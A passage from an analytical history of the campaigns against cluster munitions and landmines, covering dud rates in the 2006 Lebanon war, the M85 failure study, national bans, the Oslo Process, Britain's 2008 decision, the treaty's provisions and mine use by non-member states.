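| Rockets from a reserve battalion | 1,800 rockets, reported by soldiers to the newspaper *Haaretz*, with 644 submunitions each | 1.16 million |
| **UN estimate** | | **2.6–4 million** |
| Rockets from a regular battalion | 1,000 more, reported by reservists | 0.64 million |
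| **Human Rights Watch estimate** | | **3.2–4.6 million** |

The rocket figures are more reliable than the artillery figure, which depends on an assumed share of cluster shells. Some of those shells held 49 or 63 submunitions, not 88. However, neither total includes bombs dropped from aircraft.

Chris Clark, who ran the UN centre, estimated that 25 percent of the submunitions had failed, which implied up to a million duds. Israel put the rate below 10 percent. Even Simon Conway, a British campaigner, found an earlier UN figure of 40 percent hard to believe, according to his testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee on openparliament.ca. Clearance teams had destroyed about 140,000 duds by January 2008, based on the counts for each type in Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions*. That number was a minimum because teams were still finding new strike sites, and it was consistent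 with both Clark's estimate and Israel's.

There were good reasons to expect many submunitions to fail. Some of the American-made bombs had loading dates of September 1973, and one was still marked with a one-year warranty. Crews also fired some rockets at short range, which makes more submunitions fail. Israeli soldiers said their instructors had taught them to assume a 15 percent failure rate for the rockets, although the manufacturer claimed 5 percent.

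The UN centre had recorded 192 civilian casualties by 15 January 2008, 20 of them fatal. The Landmines Resource Center in Beirut counted 239 at about the same time. These lists cover people hurt after the fighting, mostly by duds. Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Harm* reports that 61 of the 192 were under 18 and 45 of the casualties came in the first week, as families returned to clear their homes. Duds also killed or injured 42 people clearing them. Nobody knows how many civilians the strikes themselves hit, because hospital staff were too busy during the war to ask what had caused each wound.

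Israel fired about 90 percent of the cluster munitions it used in the 2006 Lebanon war during the last 72 hours, after the UN Security Council had called for a ceasefire. Israeli officials said they had aimed at places from which Hezbollah was launching rockets, had warned residents, and had fired on villages only when they believed them nearly empty. Those precautions could protect people during an attack, but they did not protect residents from unexploded submunitions when they returned a few days later.

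The casualties were few compared with the thousands that mines were still causing each year, but the war mattered politically because the harm was easy to foresee and appeared quickly. It was also the first good opportunity to test the claim that modern submunitions were safe.

### The M85 in tests and in battle

Defenders of cluster munitions most often cited the M85, a submunition made by Israel Military Industries. A ribbon makes it fall nose first, and it should explode on impact. If it does not, a slow-burning charge, lit as the submunition arms itself, should set it off about 15 seconds later. Several governments wanted any new treaty to exempt submunitions with such a self-destruct device, or those that failed less than 1 percent of the time.

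*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared how the M85 submunition performed in tests and in Lebanon. Colin King was a former British army bomb disposal officer, Ove Dullum was the chief scientist of Norway's defence research institute, and Grethe Østern was an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the work, and Norwegian People's Aid was campaigning for a ban. But the Norwegian army owned M85s, and the defence institute had no obvious reason to make them look bad.

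A team searched on and below the ground at three sites in Lebanon and mapped each dud. It then used empty shells and other parts to work out how many shells had opened there. Each shell held 49 submunitions, so the team could calculate a failure rate without Israeli data.

| Test or site | Submunitions | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British acceptance trials | 2,940 | 22 | 0.74% |
| British test in Norway, 2005 | 8,575 | 197 | 2.3% |
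| Norwegian test, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |
| Lebanon, first site near Aytarun | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, second site near Aytarun | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, Bafliyah | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The Lebanese sample is small (no more than eight shells) and somewhat biased. The researchers learned of the sites from reports of duds, so they could not include strikes that left none. That probably makes the result too high for Lebanon as a whole, but is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. At the rate in the 2006 test, eight shells would have left about four duds, but the team found 42. Clark, who had seen many more sites, put the M85's failure rate at 5 to 10 percent, which is probably the safer estimate. King and colleagues also left out shells that had hit the ground unopened or opened too low. At Bafliyah, three such shells had left 43 duds.

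The tests were misleading partly because they took place on flat, hard gravel, where the impact fuse nearly always works. Only 35 of the 9,408 submunitions in the 2006 test needed the self-destruct device, which worked in 26 and failed in nine. Without the device, the failure rate would have been 1.38 percent instead of 1.11, so the low failure rate was weak evidence of how well the device worked.

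The design limited what the device could do, because it uses the same detonator as the impact fuse and starts only if the submunition has armed. Submunitions sit stacked inside the shell, each fuse in the hollow base of its neighbour, and as they spin out they can crush a neighbour's fuse so that it never arms. In Lebanon, about half the duds from shells that had opened normally were fully armed, which means that both fuses had failed. The rest had not armed completely, so the device could not work.

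Some manufacturers and governments counted only armed duds as hazardous. By that measure, the hazardous dud rate in the 2006 test would have been about 0.1 percent. Norwegian researchers therefore put the unarmed M85 duds from the test into a cement mixer to imitate rough handling, and about 19 percent exploded.

Self-destruct devices may still have helped. Clark reported a failure rate of 15 percent for a nearly identical Israeli submunition without one. A device that cuts duds by a third or more is worth having if an army is going to use the weapon anyway. But the devices did not achieve the 1 percent failure rate that was the basis for the proposed exemption, and even at that rate, 4 million submunitions would have left 40,000 duds in Lebanon. A failure limit would also have been hard to enforce. A state testing 10,000 submunitions could record no more than 83 failures if it wanted to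 show with 95 percent confidence that the type fails less than 1 percent of the time, and the result would apply only to the conditions of the test.

The study appeared in December 2007, too late to influence the Belgian and Norwegian decisions of 2006. Its intended readers were the governments then negotiating a treaty. Norwegian People's Aid republished it unchanged in 2025, stating in its *Notice of re-release* that no newer submunition meaningfully altered the conclusions.

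### Handicap International's casualty studies

Handicap International tried to count cluster munition victims worldwide. Its first study, *Fatal Footprint* (2006), came out on 2 November, five days before the CCW's review conference opened. The Mail & Guardian's *Civilians main cluster bomb victims* (2006) reported that the study found 11,044 confirmed casualties in 24 countries and areas, including 3,830 deaths. Civilians made up 98 percent of the casualties. The second study, *Circle of Impact* (2007), raised the number of known casualties to more than 13,000. In both years the charity suggested the true total might be about 100,000.

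The confirmed cases are the most useful part of this work because nobody had assembled them before. The 98 percent figure is the civilian share of recorded casualties, and Voice of America reported that most of the affected countries were too poor to keep good records. Soldiers hit during an attack were probably less likely to appear in such records than villagers injured by a dud years later. The true civilian share could therefore be lower, but the figure would have to be far too high for civilians not to be the main victims.

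Handicap International's estimate of 100,000 casualties is eight or nine times the number of known cases, and the organization was already campaigning for a ban when it published the figure. If the estimate covers the four decades since the Vietnam War, it averages roughly 2,500 casualties a year, far fewer than the annual estimates for mines in the 1990s.

The 2007 study also estimated how many submunitions were still in the ground. *Ongoing dangers of cluster bomblets* (2007), a news report, explains the calculation. Forces had dropped about 440 million submunitions on nine countries since 1965, and failure rates of 5 to 30 percent would leave 22 to 132 million duds. That range counts every submunition that failed on landing, including those removed over forty years by clearance teams, scrap collectors and accidents, so fewer remained.

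### Belgium bans the weapon and its financing

Philippe Mahoux, a Socialist senator, introduced a Belgian bill in April 2005, a week after Handicap International and others briefed journalists and banks on companies that made cluster munitions. The defence ministry asked the Senate to exempt submunitions with self-destruct devices, which it said would help Belgium meet its commitments to NATO. The Senate refused and passed the bill unanimously in July.

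In the lower house, the opposition came from industry. No Belgian company still made mines when Belgium banned them in 1995, but this time two firms, Forges de Zeebrugge and Mecar, were developing cluster munitions, and they warned of job losses in Wallonia. The industry proposed exempting weapons with fewer than ten submunitions and a failure rate below 1 percent. Handicap International responded with a petition of more than 200,000 signatures, and it took journalists to Kosovo to see the weapons' effects. Workers from Forges de Zeebrugge demonstrated against Mahoux's bill, and a week later, on 16 February 2006, the house passed it by 112 votes to 2, with 22 abstentions.

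Party leaders then agreed on a second law to narrow the first. It exempted submunitions containing only smoke or electronic countermeasures. It also exempted systems designed solely to destroy armoured vehicles, provided they could not saturate an area or be set off by a person's presence or touch. Borrie quotes the political scientist Margarita Petrova, who thought the wording was vague enough for campaigners, industry and the army each to read it as they wished. Even so, the exemption depended on how a weapon found its target, so a conventional submunition remained illegal however reliable its maker claimed it was.

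Belgium's ban took effect in June 2006 and covered use, production, stockpiling and trade. The Monitor's *Belgium Cluster Munition Ban Policy* records the destruction of 115,210 artillery shells containing 10.1 million submunitions. All were American types without self-destruct devices, so the exemption the defence ministry had requested would not have covered them. The law allowed three years for destruction, but the army finished in August 2010, more than a year late.

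In March 2007 Belgium became the first country to ban investment in companies that produce cluster munitions. The act also covered anti-personnel mines. Norway's state petroleum fund had excluded manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Thales in 2005, but that decision covered only the fund's own investments, whereas Belgium's act also applied to private financiers. Borrie thought the Norwegian exclusions had probably hurt the companies' reputations more than their finances.

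### Norway fails its own test

Norway had tried for several years to distinguish acceptable cluster munitions from unacceptable ones. It scrapped its old air-dropped bombs but kept 53,000 artillery shells that the armed forces called "cargo ammunition", about 40 percent of its artillery ammunition. In July 2004 its delegates told the CCW that Norway would accept no submunition with a failure rate above 1 percent, whatever the weather or terrain.

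A new coalition government promised in October 2005 to work for an international ban. Østern and Tormod Strand, a television journalist, then established that the cargo ammunition was cluster munitions and that one of the two types contained M85s. News also emerged that tests of the British and Norwegian M85s had produced failure rates of about 2 percent. In May 2006 the defence ministry suspended all use until it had retested the failure rates, which it did on a larger scale that autumn.

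The failure rate of 1.11 percent was just over the limit, and the rate for the army's other type of submunition was slightly below it. Under the 2004 rule, Norway could have kept the second type in service, but in November 2006 it extended the moratorium to the whole stock until states had agreed on a treaty. By then the government no longer used failure rates to decide whether the weapon was acceptable.

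### Austria and the other moratoria

The other national measures to early 2008 appear in a chronology in Human Rights Watch's *Meeting the Challenge* (2010). With the Belgian and Norwegian measures, they were as follows:

| Country | Date | Measure | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | May 2006, extended in November | Moratorium, at first until further tests, then until a treaty was adopted | Use |
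| Belgium | June 2006 | Law | Use, production, stockpiling and trade, with the exemptions described above |
| Hungary | May 2007 | Moratorium until a binding agreement | Use |
| Croatia | December 2007 | Moratorium | Use, production and transfer |
| Austria | January 2008 | Law | Use, production, transfer and stockpiling; stocks to be destroyed within three years |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | February 2008 | Pledge until an international agreement | Use |
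| Bulgaria | February 2008 | Moratorium until a treaty took effect | Use |

Only Belgium and Austria adopted comprehensive bans. The five other governments could keep their stocks, and at least four tied their restraint to a treaty still under negotiation. Only Norway's moratorium had depended on failure rates, and Norway dropped that condition in November 2006. Technical criteria remained in Britain's plan to keep submunitions with self-destruct devices and in the export limits that the US Congress passed in December 2007.

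Several governments had given up mines before Canada issued its invitation in 1996, but at the corresponding point in the cluster munition process, only Belgium had a ban in law. Borrie writes that Belgium's example helped persuade Norwegian officials to act. However, Belgian diplomats seemed embarrassed by the law, and Belgium never joined the core group for the new treaty. Most of the other national measures came after negotiations had started and probably owed more to them than to Belgium.

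### The CCW conference of November 2006

Campaigners had treated the CCW's review conference as the deciding moment since at least 2005. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, a veteran of the mine campaign, had advised colleagues not to abandon the CCW before then, because he expected governments to be more willing to negotiate elsewhere once it had plainly failed. Progress in the CCW already looked unlikely. China and Russia had blocked a protocol on anti-vehicle mines in 2005, and Russia, Pakistan and the United States had seen no need for binding rules to prevent submunitions from becoming duds.

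On 24 October 2006, before the CCW conference opened, Norway pledged to lead the creation of an international ban on cluster munitions. The next day, 30 states proposed that the CCW negotiate a protocol on the weapons. At the conference, which ran from 7 to 17 November, 25 states formally supported negotiating a ban. Israel did not support the proposal for talks, and the conference rejected it. Supporters of a ban were a minority of the members, as they probably had been on mines in 1996, so majority voting would not have produced a ban either. But the consensus rule did prevent the 30 states from starting even a more modest negotiation within the CCW.

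Some Norwegian officials worried that a separate process would damage relations with the United States. But Steffen Kongstad, the diplomat leading the government's cluster munition project, had worked on the Mine Ban Treaty and doubted that the CCW would ever agree on strong rules. On 17 November, the last day of the conference, Norway announced that it would start its own negotiations.

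## The Oslo Process and Britain's 2008 decision

Norway's announcement angered the British delegation in Geneva. In less than a week, Britain had put together an agreement for another year of expert talks within the CCW, and its head of delegation told Borrie that Norway had undercut this work. Norway still wanted Britain at its conference. Its foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, thought that if Britain attended, others would find it harder to call the project hostile to NATO. Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, accepted the invitation in January 2007. Norway had proposed a parallel track to the CCW, but she wrote that Britain did not want a parallel track, underlining "not" and "parallel" in ink.

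The conference took place in Oslo on 22 and 23 February 2007. Of the 49 governments there, 46, including those of Britain, France and Germany, endorsed a declaration. They committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This wording let governments with incompatible aims join the same process. Britain could take it to mean that some types were acceptable, while Austria and Mexico could work for a ban on all of them.

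### From Oslo to Wellington

Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru formed the core group, which drafted the text and steered the talks. The main meetings were as follows:

| Meeting | Governments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo, February 2007 | 49 | Declaration setting the aim and the deadline |
| Lima, May 2007 | 68 | First discussion text, based largely on the Mine Ban Treaty |
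| Vienna, December 2007 | 138 registered | Agreement on the less contentious exemptions |
| Wellington, February 2008 | 124 | Declaration sending a draft treaty to Dublin |
| Dublin, May 2008 | 107 | Adoption of the treaty |

The membership of the Oslo Process changed as it grew, according to Borrie's *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (2008). Most of the governments at Oslo were from developed countries and belonged to the CCW. From Lima onwards, many came from Africa, Asia and Latin America, and some had unexploded submunitions on their own land. Many of these governments, which other delegates called the "teetotallers", wanted no exemptions for explosive submunitions and no delay before the ban took effect.

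About 15 governments on the other side, most of them American allies, called themselves "like-minded". Britain, France, Germany and Japan were among the most active. Some governments wanted to keep particular weapons. Others, such as Australia, had none but worried about fighting alongside the United States, which stayed out of the treaty.

The core group drafted the definition in a way that favoured those who wanted a total ban. Its text for the Vienna meeting dropped the words about unacceptable harm and treated every weapon of this kind as a cluster munition, leaving spaces for exclusions. As in the mine campaign, this put the burden of proof on the weapon's defenders, because a government that wanted to keep a weapon had to explain publicly why it should be excluded. The Cluster Munition Coalition could demand evidence from them without having to say where it would draw the line itself.

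France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Britain argued at the Vienna meeting that accurate and reliable submunitions should stay legal, citing the ICRC's criticism of "inaccurate and unreliable" ones. The ICRC objected that it had been describing almost every existing cluster munition, not proposing an exemption. The study of M85 failures in Lebanon, released at the same meeting, weakened the case for self-destruct devices. By the end, delegates broadly accepted exclusions for munitions with harmless contents such as smoke and flares, leaving open only whether any explosive weapons should also be excluded.

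The like-minded group went to Wellington determined to get its proposals into the draft. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who chaired the meeting, refused to negotiate the text before Dublin and put the group's proposals in a separate compendium. The group feared that if the Dublin conference came to a vote, the draft would have an advantage over anything in the compendium. Several of its members complained about the process but endorsed the Wellington declaration, because only governments that endorsed it could take full part in the final talks.

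### What came from Ottawa and what was new

The organisers modelled much of the Oslo Process on the Ottawa Process. In both cases, a core group took negotiations outside the CCW, set a deadline and used a declaration to decide who could negotiate. Campaigners attended the meetings as observers. Some of the same people took part in both, including Steffen Kongstad for Norway and Steve Goose for Human Rights Watch.

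The ICBL had spent years building national campaigns against landmines, but Norway's timetable left the Cluster Munition Coalition little time to do the same, and one campaigner described the coalition to Borrie as "very top-heavy". British organisations also doubted that mass protest would work, because more than a million people had marched in London in February 2003 without stopping the invasion of Iraq. The coalition concentrated on ministers, members of parliament and journalists, and hired full-time staff. The ICBL added cluster munitions to its work in December 2006 and hired a campaigner with Norwegian money, which meant that the government leading the negotiations was paying for some of the lobbying of other governments.

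Mines had already injured people in dozens of countries when governments met in Ottawa, whereas the case against cluster munitions depended more on what might happen if their use spread. Common Dreams (2008) reported that at least 14 countries had used cluster munitions and at least 76 held stocks. This made a ban easier to accept for governments that had never used the weapon, but it also meant that more of the participants had stocks they would lose.

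The United States stayed away from the negotiations, unlike in 1997, and lobbied its allies in private. It also supported a November 2007 CCW decision to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions, which gave those allies another forum if they disliked the Oslo text, but those talks later failed. But opinion in Washington was divided. Patrick Leahy, who had sponsored the mine export moratorium, wrote with Senator Dianne Feinstein to wish the Dublin negotiators success, and he briefly visited the conference.

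### Britain's case for the M85 and the M73

In March 2007, a month after the Oslo conference, Britain withdrew the air-dropped BL755 and the M26 artillery rocket, which it called its "dumb" cluster munitions. Neither had a self-destruct device. That left two types in service, which Dawn's *UK to phase out use of cluster bombs* identifies as the artillery-fired M85 and the helicopter-launched M73.

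British negotiators argued for exempting the M85 because it had a self-destruct device. They also sought an exemption for the M73, carried in rockets on Apache helicopters, because it was a "direct fire" weapon, meaning the crew aimed it straight at the target instead of firing over a distance at an area. With both exemptions, Britain could join a ban without giving up any cluster munitions it still had in service. The new prime minister, Gordon Brown, said in November 2007 that he wanted to ban cluster munitions that caused unacceptable harm, but he had not yet committed to giving up either weapon.

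The news report *Cluster bombs were used in Iraq and Lebanon* says that the Foreign Office and the Department for International Development had long wanted a ban, while the Ministry of Defence fought to keep the weapons. Campaigners saw this division on 30 January 2008, at a breakfast in the office of David Miliband, by then foreign secretary. Des Browne, the defence secretary, insisted that the army needed the M85, but the campaigners left believing that the government wanted to join the treaty.

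Two British charities, Landmine Action and Oxfam, led the lobbying. Oxfam, which was also working with the government on a proposed treaty to regulate the arms trade, argued that Britain could hardly claim to lead on that treaty while obstructing the one on cluster munitions. The charities worked with politicians from several parties and commissioned a poll of nearly 2,000 adults. Almost 80 percent thought Britain should support a ban, and half said they would be very disappointed if it did not. Polls paid for by campaigners deserve some caution, and people can support a ban without caring much about it. The result was still useful to campaigners, who told their political contacts that walking out would be a public relations disaster.

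On 19 May, the day the Dublin conference opened, *The Times* printed a letter from several retired generals, including Lord Ramsbotham, Sir Michael Rose and Sir Rupert Smith. They urged the government to give up its remaining stocks and support the strongest possible ban. The letter was part of the campaign, since the idea came from Simon Conway, the director of Landmine Action. But the signatories had commanded troops and were hard to dismiss as naive.

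A similar letter from retired American officers had not persuaded President Clinton to give up mines, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff could cite a possible war in Korea as a reason to keep them. Borrie mentions no comparable British war plan that depended on the M85 or the M73. If there was none, Brown probably found it easier to overrule his military advisers.

### Brown's decision during the Dublin conference

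Delegates met at Croke Park, a sports stadium, under the Irish ambassador Dáithí O'Ceallaigh. He told them at the start that they would adopt a treaty by the end of the following week. They had to finish by lunchtime on Friday 30 May because Céline Dion was singing there that evening.

Brown first intervened on 21 May. His spokesman said he had told the negotiators to "work intensively" for a ban on weapons that caused unacceptable harm, and had asked the defence ministry to check whether the two remaining types put civilians at risk. In a statement on 22 May, the Cluster Munition Coalition (2008) quoted Conway as saying he now expected Britain to give up both. The same day, MacKay completed a draft definition that would outlaw the M85 and the M73. If the definition survived, Britain would have to give up these weapons or stay out of the treaty.

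That same day Labour lost a parliamentary by-election in Crewe and Nantwich, a seat it had held by 7,000 votes. Brown's government had little good news, and a humanitarian treaty could provide some. Borrie suspects that the government had in effect decided to join by the middle of the first week and that its negotiators then held out for better terms. He bases this on how quickly several British objections disappeared on the evening of 27 May. The inference is reasonable, but cabinet records would be better evidence.

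On 28 May Brown announced that Britain would take all its cluster munitions out of service. Dawn's *UK to scrap all cluster bombs says Brown* quoted him as hoping to "break the log jam" in Dublin. In the *Independent*'s *UK to scrap cluster bombs as call for world ban renewed*, Colin Brown (2008) reported that the prime minister had overruled defence chiefs' objections. A Foreign Office letter of 9 June from Cooke (2008), in *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence*, confirmed that the weapons, including the M85, had already been withdrawn.

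Journalists gave Brown much of the credit for the treaty. Puehler's *At an international conference in Dublin* (2008) called Brown's announcement a breakthrough. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Brown Commits To Banning All Cluster Bombs* (2008) described Britain's attachment to its two types as a major sticking point throughout the process. But by 28 May most of the text, including the definition, was ready, and O'Ceallaigh's team believed they would get a treaty with or without Britain. France had announced during the first week that it would scrap its M26 rockets.

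Britain's decision probably mattered most to other American allies that held cluster munitions, which would have found it harder to join if Britain had refused. Zambia also praised the decision when endorsing the final text on behalf of the African states. On the last day, Germany renounced every type of cluster munition, and Japan, which had indicated that it might not support the text, joined the consensus. Japan was also under pressure from its own press and campaigners, so Britain's example does not fully explain its change of position.

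Britain's decision is better evidence that a treaty process can change policy than decisions by countries that gave up weapons they no longer wanted. Britain gave up two types that its defence ministry had in service and had argued for keeping. Parliament then passed the Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act 2010, which makes it a crime to use, make, hold or transfer the weapons, and Britain ratified the treaty in May 2010. By December 2013 it had destroyed its entire stockpile of about 190,000 cluster munitions, which contained some 39 million submunitions. That total includes the older types withdrawn in 2007, so Brown's decision accounts for only part of it.

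### What the treaty bans

The text that the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) issued on 30 May has 23 articles. Article 1 forbids members "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions, or to help anyone else do so. Article 2 defines a cluster munition as a conventional weapon designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It excludes weapons that release only smoke, flares or electronic countermeasures, and those designed exclusively for air defence. Any other weapon with explosive submunitions under 20 kilograms is legal only if it meets five conditions:

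- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it, for example when a battery runs flat.

Earlier proposals would have accepted one such feature. Requiring all five outlawed the M85, the M73 and almost every other type in the participants' arsenals, including Spanish and Swedish models with electronic safety features. The German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, artillery shells that each carry two submunitions with sensors to find a vehicle, remained legal. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon works on a similar principle, and its manufacturer, Textron, had sent representatives to brief researchers and campaigners. The treaty still bans it because it carries too many submunitions and they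 are too light.

The weight limits came from Ove Dullum, the Norwegian defence scientist who had worked on the M85 study. France wanted an upper limit so that it could keep the APACHE, a missile for attacking runways, and French officials had discussed the idea with Norway before the conference. Weapons that European countries owned therefore partly shaped the exclusions. The exclusions still follow from the humanitarian aim, because two heavy submunitions that each target a vehicle cannot cover a wide area with duds as hundreds of unguided ones can.

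Some campaigners felt betrayed by this. Their banner at Croke Park called for no exceptions, and they had spent months persuading governments that wanted a total ban to hold out for one. The coalition's negotiators answered that refusing to discuss exclusions would have left the matter to governments that wanted broad ones. They also noted that the treaty excludes weapons that have the five features "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects". They took this to mean that a weapon with all five features would still be illegal if it had such effects. The wording supports this reading, though governments that own weapons with these features have little reason to accept it.

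The Irish also worried that a dispenser fixed to an aircraft might not count as a munition. In Vietnam, American bombers had carried large boxes called Hayes dispensers, and a B-52 with two of them could drop 77,040 small grenades. Article 1 therefore extends the ban to bomblets released from dispensers. Britain did not want this to outlaw the launch pods for its helicopter rockets, so delegates limited the provision to bomblets that are "not self-propelled".

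Germany, Slovakia and Switzerland had proposed a transition period during which members could still use banned weapons. When O'Ceallaigh raised the idea on the first Friday, nearly 60 delegations spoke against it, and he left it out.

### Destruction, clearance and past users

Members had more time to destroy their stocks than under the Mine Ban Treaty, because many armies would have to buy replacements:

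| Duty | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy stocks | 4 years | 8 years, with extensions of up to 4 years at a time |
| Clear contaminated land | 10 years, with extensions of up to 10 years at a time | 10 years, with extensions of up to 5 years at a time |
| Ratifications needed for entry into force | 40 | 30 |

Members may keep a few submunitions for training, as under the Mine Ban Treaty, and for developing countermeasures. They must report each year how they use them, which should make it harder to keep a large reserve and claim it is for these purposes. Belgium initially kept 300 artillery shells for training and had 186 left by April 2020, according to The Monitor. The duty to assist victims also covers the families and communities of those killed or injured. The rules on reservations and withdrawal match those of the Mine Ban Treaty.

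The treaty makes the country where the submunitions lie responsible for clearing them, whoever fired them. Lebanon thought this unfair and wanted past users to share the burden. The compromise text "encouraged" them to help. On the last afternoon of negotiations, Lebanon threatened to reject the treaty unless this became "strongly encouraged", which still would not oblige past users to help. O'Ceallaigh had just told campaigners that he could not change a word. He asked the British delegation, which got approval from London in two minutes. He then presented the change to the conference as a correction.

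### Article 21 and joint operations

The ban on assistance worried American allies more than any other obligation. If a Canadian unit called for American fire support and the Americans answered with cluster munitions, the Canadians might have committed a crime. American officials made much broader claims. On 21 May Stephen Mull of the State Department told reporters that the draft would prevent American warships from joining relief operations with treaty members, because most US units had cluster munitions in their inventory. Borrie reports that his claim puzzled officials from other NATO countries. Norway, also a NATO member, had argued throughout that the treaty posed no special problem for alliances.

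Norway had hoped to lead the talks on this subject, but the like-minded group distrusted it. O'Ceallaigh chose Christine Schraner Burgener of Switzerland, a neutral country that belonged to the group. She worked with about 20 delegations in a small room, which other governments resented. The result was a new Article 21 with four paragraphs:

1. Members must encourage other states to join.
2. They must tell non-members they work with about their obligations and make their "best efforts" to discourage them from using cluster munitions.
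3. "Notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1", their forces may take part in operations with non-members that might do things the treaty prohibits.
4. Paragraph 3 does not allow a member to develop, produce or acquire cluster munitions, or to stockpile, transfer or use them itself. Nor may it expressly request their use where the choice of munition is exclusively its own.

On the looser reading, "notwithstanding" sets aside the whole of Article 1 during joint operations, including the ban on assistance. Members then need to avoid only the acts listed in paragraph 4, which do not include assistance. An officer could ask an ally for an air strike knowing that the ally might choose cluster munitions.

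On the stricter reading, paragraph 3 confirms only that serving alongside a non-member is not in itself a breach. Members still may not knowingly help with a cluster munition attack, for example by selecting its targets. Paragraph 2 supports this reading, since a government can hardly discourage an ally from using a weapon while helping to use it. Belgium took this position in 2009, when its foreign minister told the Senate that it would not assist other states with a view to their using the weapon. A leaked American cable from the previous December suggests more flexibility. It reports a senior Belgian official as saying that use by a non-signatory was not a "Belgian matter" and that Belgium could accept it during a joint mission. Accepting an ally's decision differs from assisting with it, but the two may be hard to separate in a combined headquarters.

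The negotiating history favours the looser reading on assistance. Norway's lawyers proposed text stating that the article did not modify members' obligations, but the like-minded group preferred Schraner's wording. On the final day the Cluster Munition Coalition asked to replace "notwithstanding" with "without prejudice to". Canada's head of delegation called this change a red line, and Britain also refused it. The coalition later described Article 21 as the only stain on the treaty. Goose thought the wording was deliberately ambiguous but expected it to make no humanitarian difference, because he did not believe a member would ever knowingly help with an attack.

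American bases in Britain and on the Indian Ocean island of Diego Garcia were a further problem for Britain. The United States controlled the bases and probably kept cluster munitions there, but Britain was legally responsible for them. Italy and Japan had similar concerns. Britain wanted the article to say that a member could "host" non-members engaged in prohibited activities. Many delegations saw this as permission to evade the treaty, and Britain dropped the demand on the evening of 27 May.

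The treaty therefore does not specify whether a member may let an ally store cluster munitions on its territory. Paragraph 4 forbids a member "to itself stockpile" them, which arguably allows it to host someone else's stocks. But the conference had refused to permit hosting explicitly, and providing storage looks like prohibited assistance. Britain's 2010 Act let the foreign secretary authorise visiting forces to hold the weapons. Ministers said that by late 2011 the government had used this power only to let the United States remove its stocks. The removal ended the practical dispute, but the legal question remained unresolved.

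According to the Arms Control Association's *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty*, Article 21 made it much easier for American allies to support the treaty. The United States arguably gained more by staying away from the Dublin talks than it had by attending the 1997 mine talks, where delegates rejected nearly all its demands. Its allies wanted to join the treaty but needed a way to keep working with American forces, which gave other governments a reason to accommodate them.

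### Adoption and entry into force

The 107 participating governments adopted the treaty by consensus on 30 May 2008. Finland, Estonia and Slovakia said they would have to consider whether to join. Human Rights Watch (2009) records that 94 states signed it in Oslo on 3 and 4 December, compared with 122 at the Mine Ban Treaty's signing ceremony. Laos, the country with the most unexploded submunitions, was one of the first to sign. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan did not attend.

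The treaty entered into force on 1 August 2010, 20 months after the signing ceremony and five months after the end of the month in which the thirtieth state ratified it. The Mine Ban Treaty had taken 15 months from signing, although it needed ten more ratifications.

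## How states outside the treaties behaved, 1999–2021

By 2021 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 members and 33 countries remained outside it. The treaty did not require those 33 to stop using, making, selling or keeping anti-personnel mines, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions placed no duties on its non-members either. Bower argued that a treaty can still change non-members' conduct because other governments start to judge them by its standard. According to a review in E-International Relations, he found that some non-members had partly adapted to the mine ban, while others relied on alternative legal arrangements to avoid it.

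### Mine use by governments

Several non-members laid mines on a large scale in the treaty's first years. Russian forces used them in Chechnya in the war that began in 1999, and India and Pakistan mined long stretches of their common border during the crisis that began in December 2001. All three governments had already limited or stopped exporting mines, but they still laid them when they expected to fight.

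By the 2010s, very few governments were using landmines. The table uses the 2014, 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021 editions of Landmine Monitor, the ICBL's yearly report.

| Edition | Governments confirmed to have laid mines | Countries where armed groups did so |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Myanmar, Syria | at least 7 |
| 2018 | Myanmar | at least 8 |
| 2019 | Myanmar | 6 |
| 2020 | Myanmar | at least 6 |
| 2021 | Myanmar | at least 6 |

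These figures include only confirmed cases, so the true numbers may be higher. South Korean intelligence officials said in 2020 that North Korea had mined parts of its border with China, and Armenia's acting prime minister said in May 2021 that his soldiers had mined sections of Armenia's border. Landmine Monitor counted neither country as a confirmed user. Its researchers also had little access to parts of Syria. Even if a few more states were counted, most of the 33 non-members were not laying mines.

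Myanmar's army has laid mines in every year since the first Landmine Monitor in 1999. In July 2019 a defence official told Landmine Monitor that small units in border areas laid mines around their positions, and that the army also mined around microwave towers. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the army had planted mines in 2017 with the intended or foreseeable effect of killing or injuring Rohingya civilians as they fled to Bangladesh. It also thought the army had probably mined the border to discourage refugees from returning.

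Syria's government began mining its borders with Turkey and Lebanon in late 2011, and an official acknowledged it. In April 2014 government forces scattered Chinese-made Type 84 mines in the Golan Heights. The Type 84 is nominally an anti-vehicle mine, but its magnetic fuse is so sensitive that a person carrying a camera can set it off. Landmine Monitor again reported mine use by the Syrian government in its 2017 edition.

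Both governments were fighting for control of their own territory, and both already faced international condemnation for killing civilians by other means. Criticism of their mines probably did them little additional harm. If the treaty affected non-members through their reputations, it would have affected these governments least.

### How much stocks really fell

Landmine Monitor used to estimate that non-members together held about 160 million anti-personnel mines. In 2014 it cut the estimate to less than 50 million, almost entirely because of new information about China.

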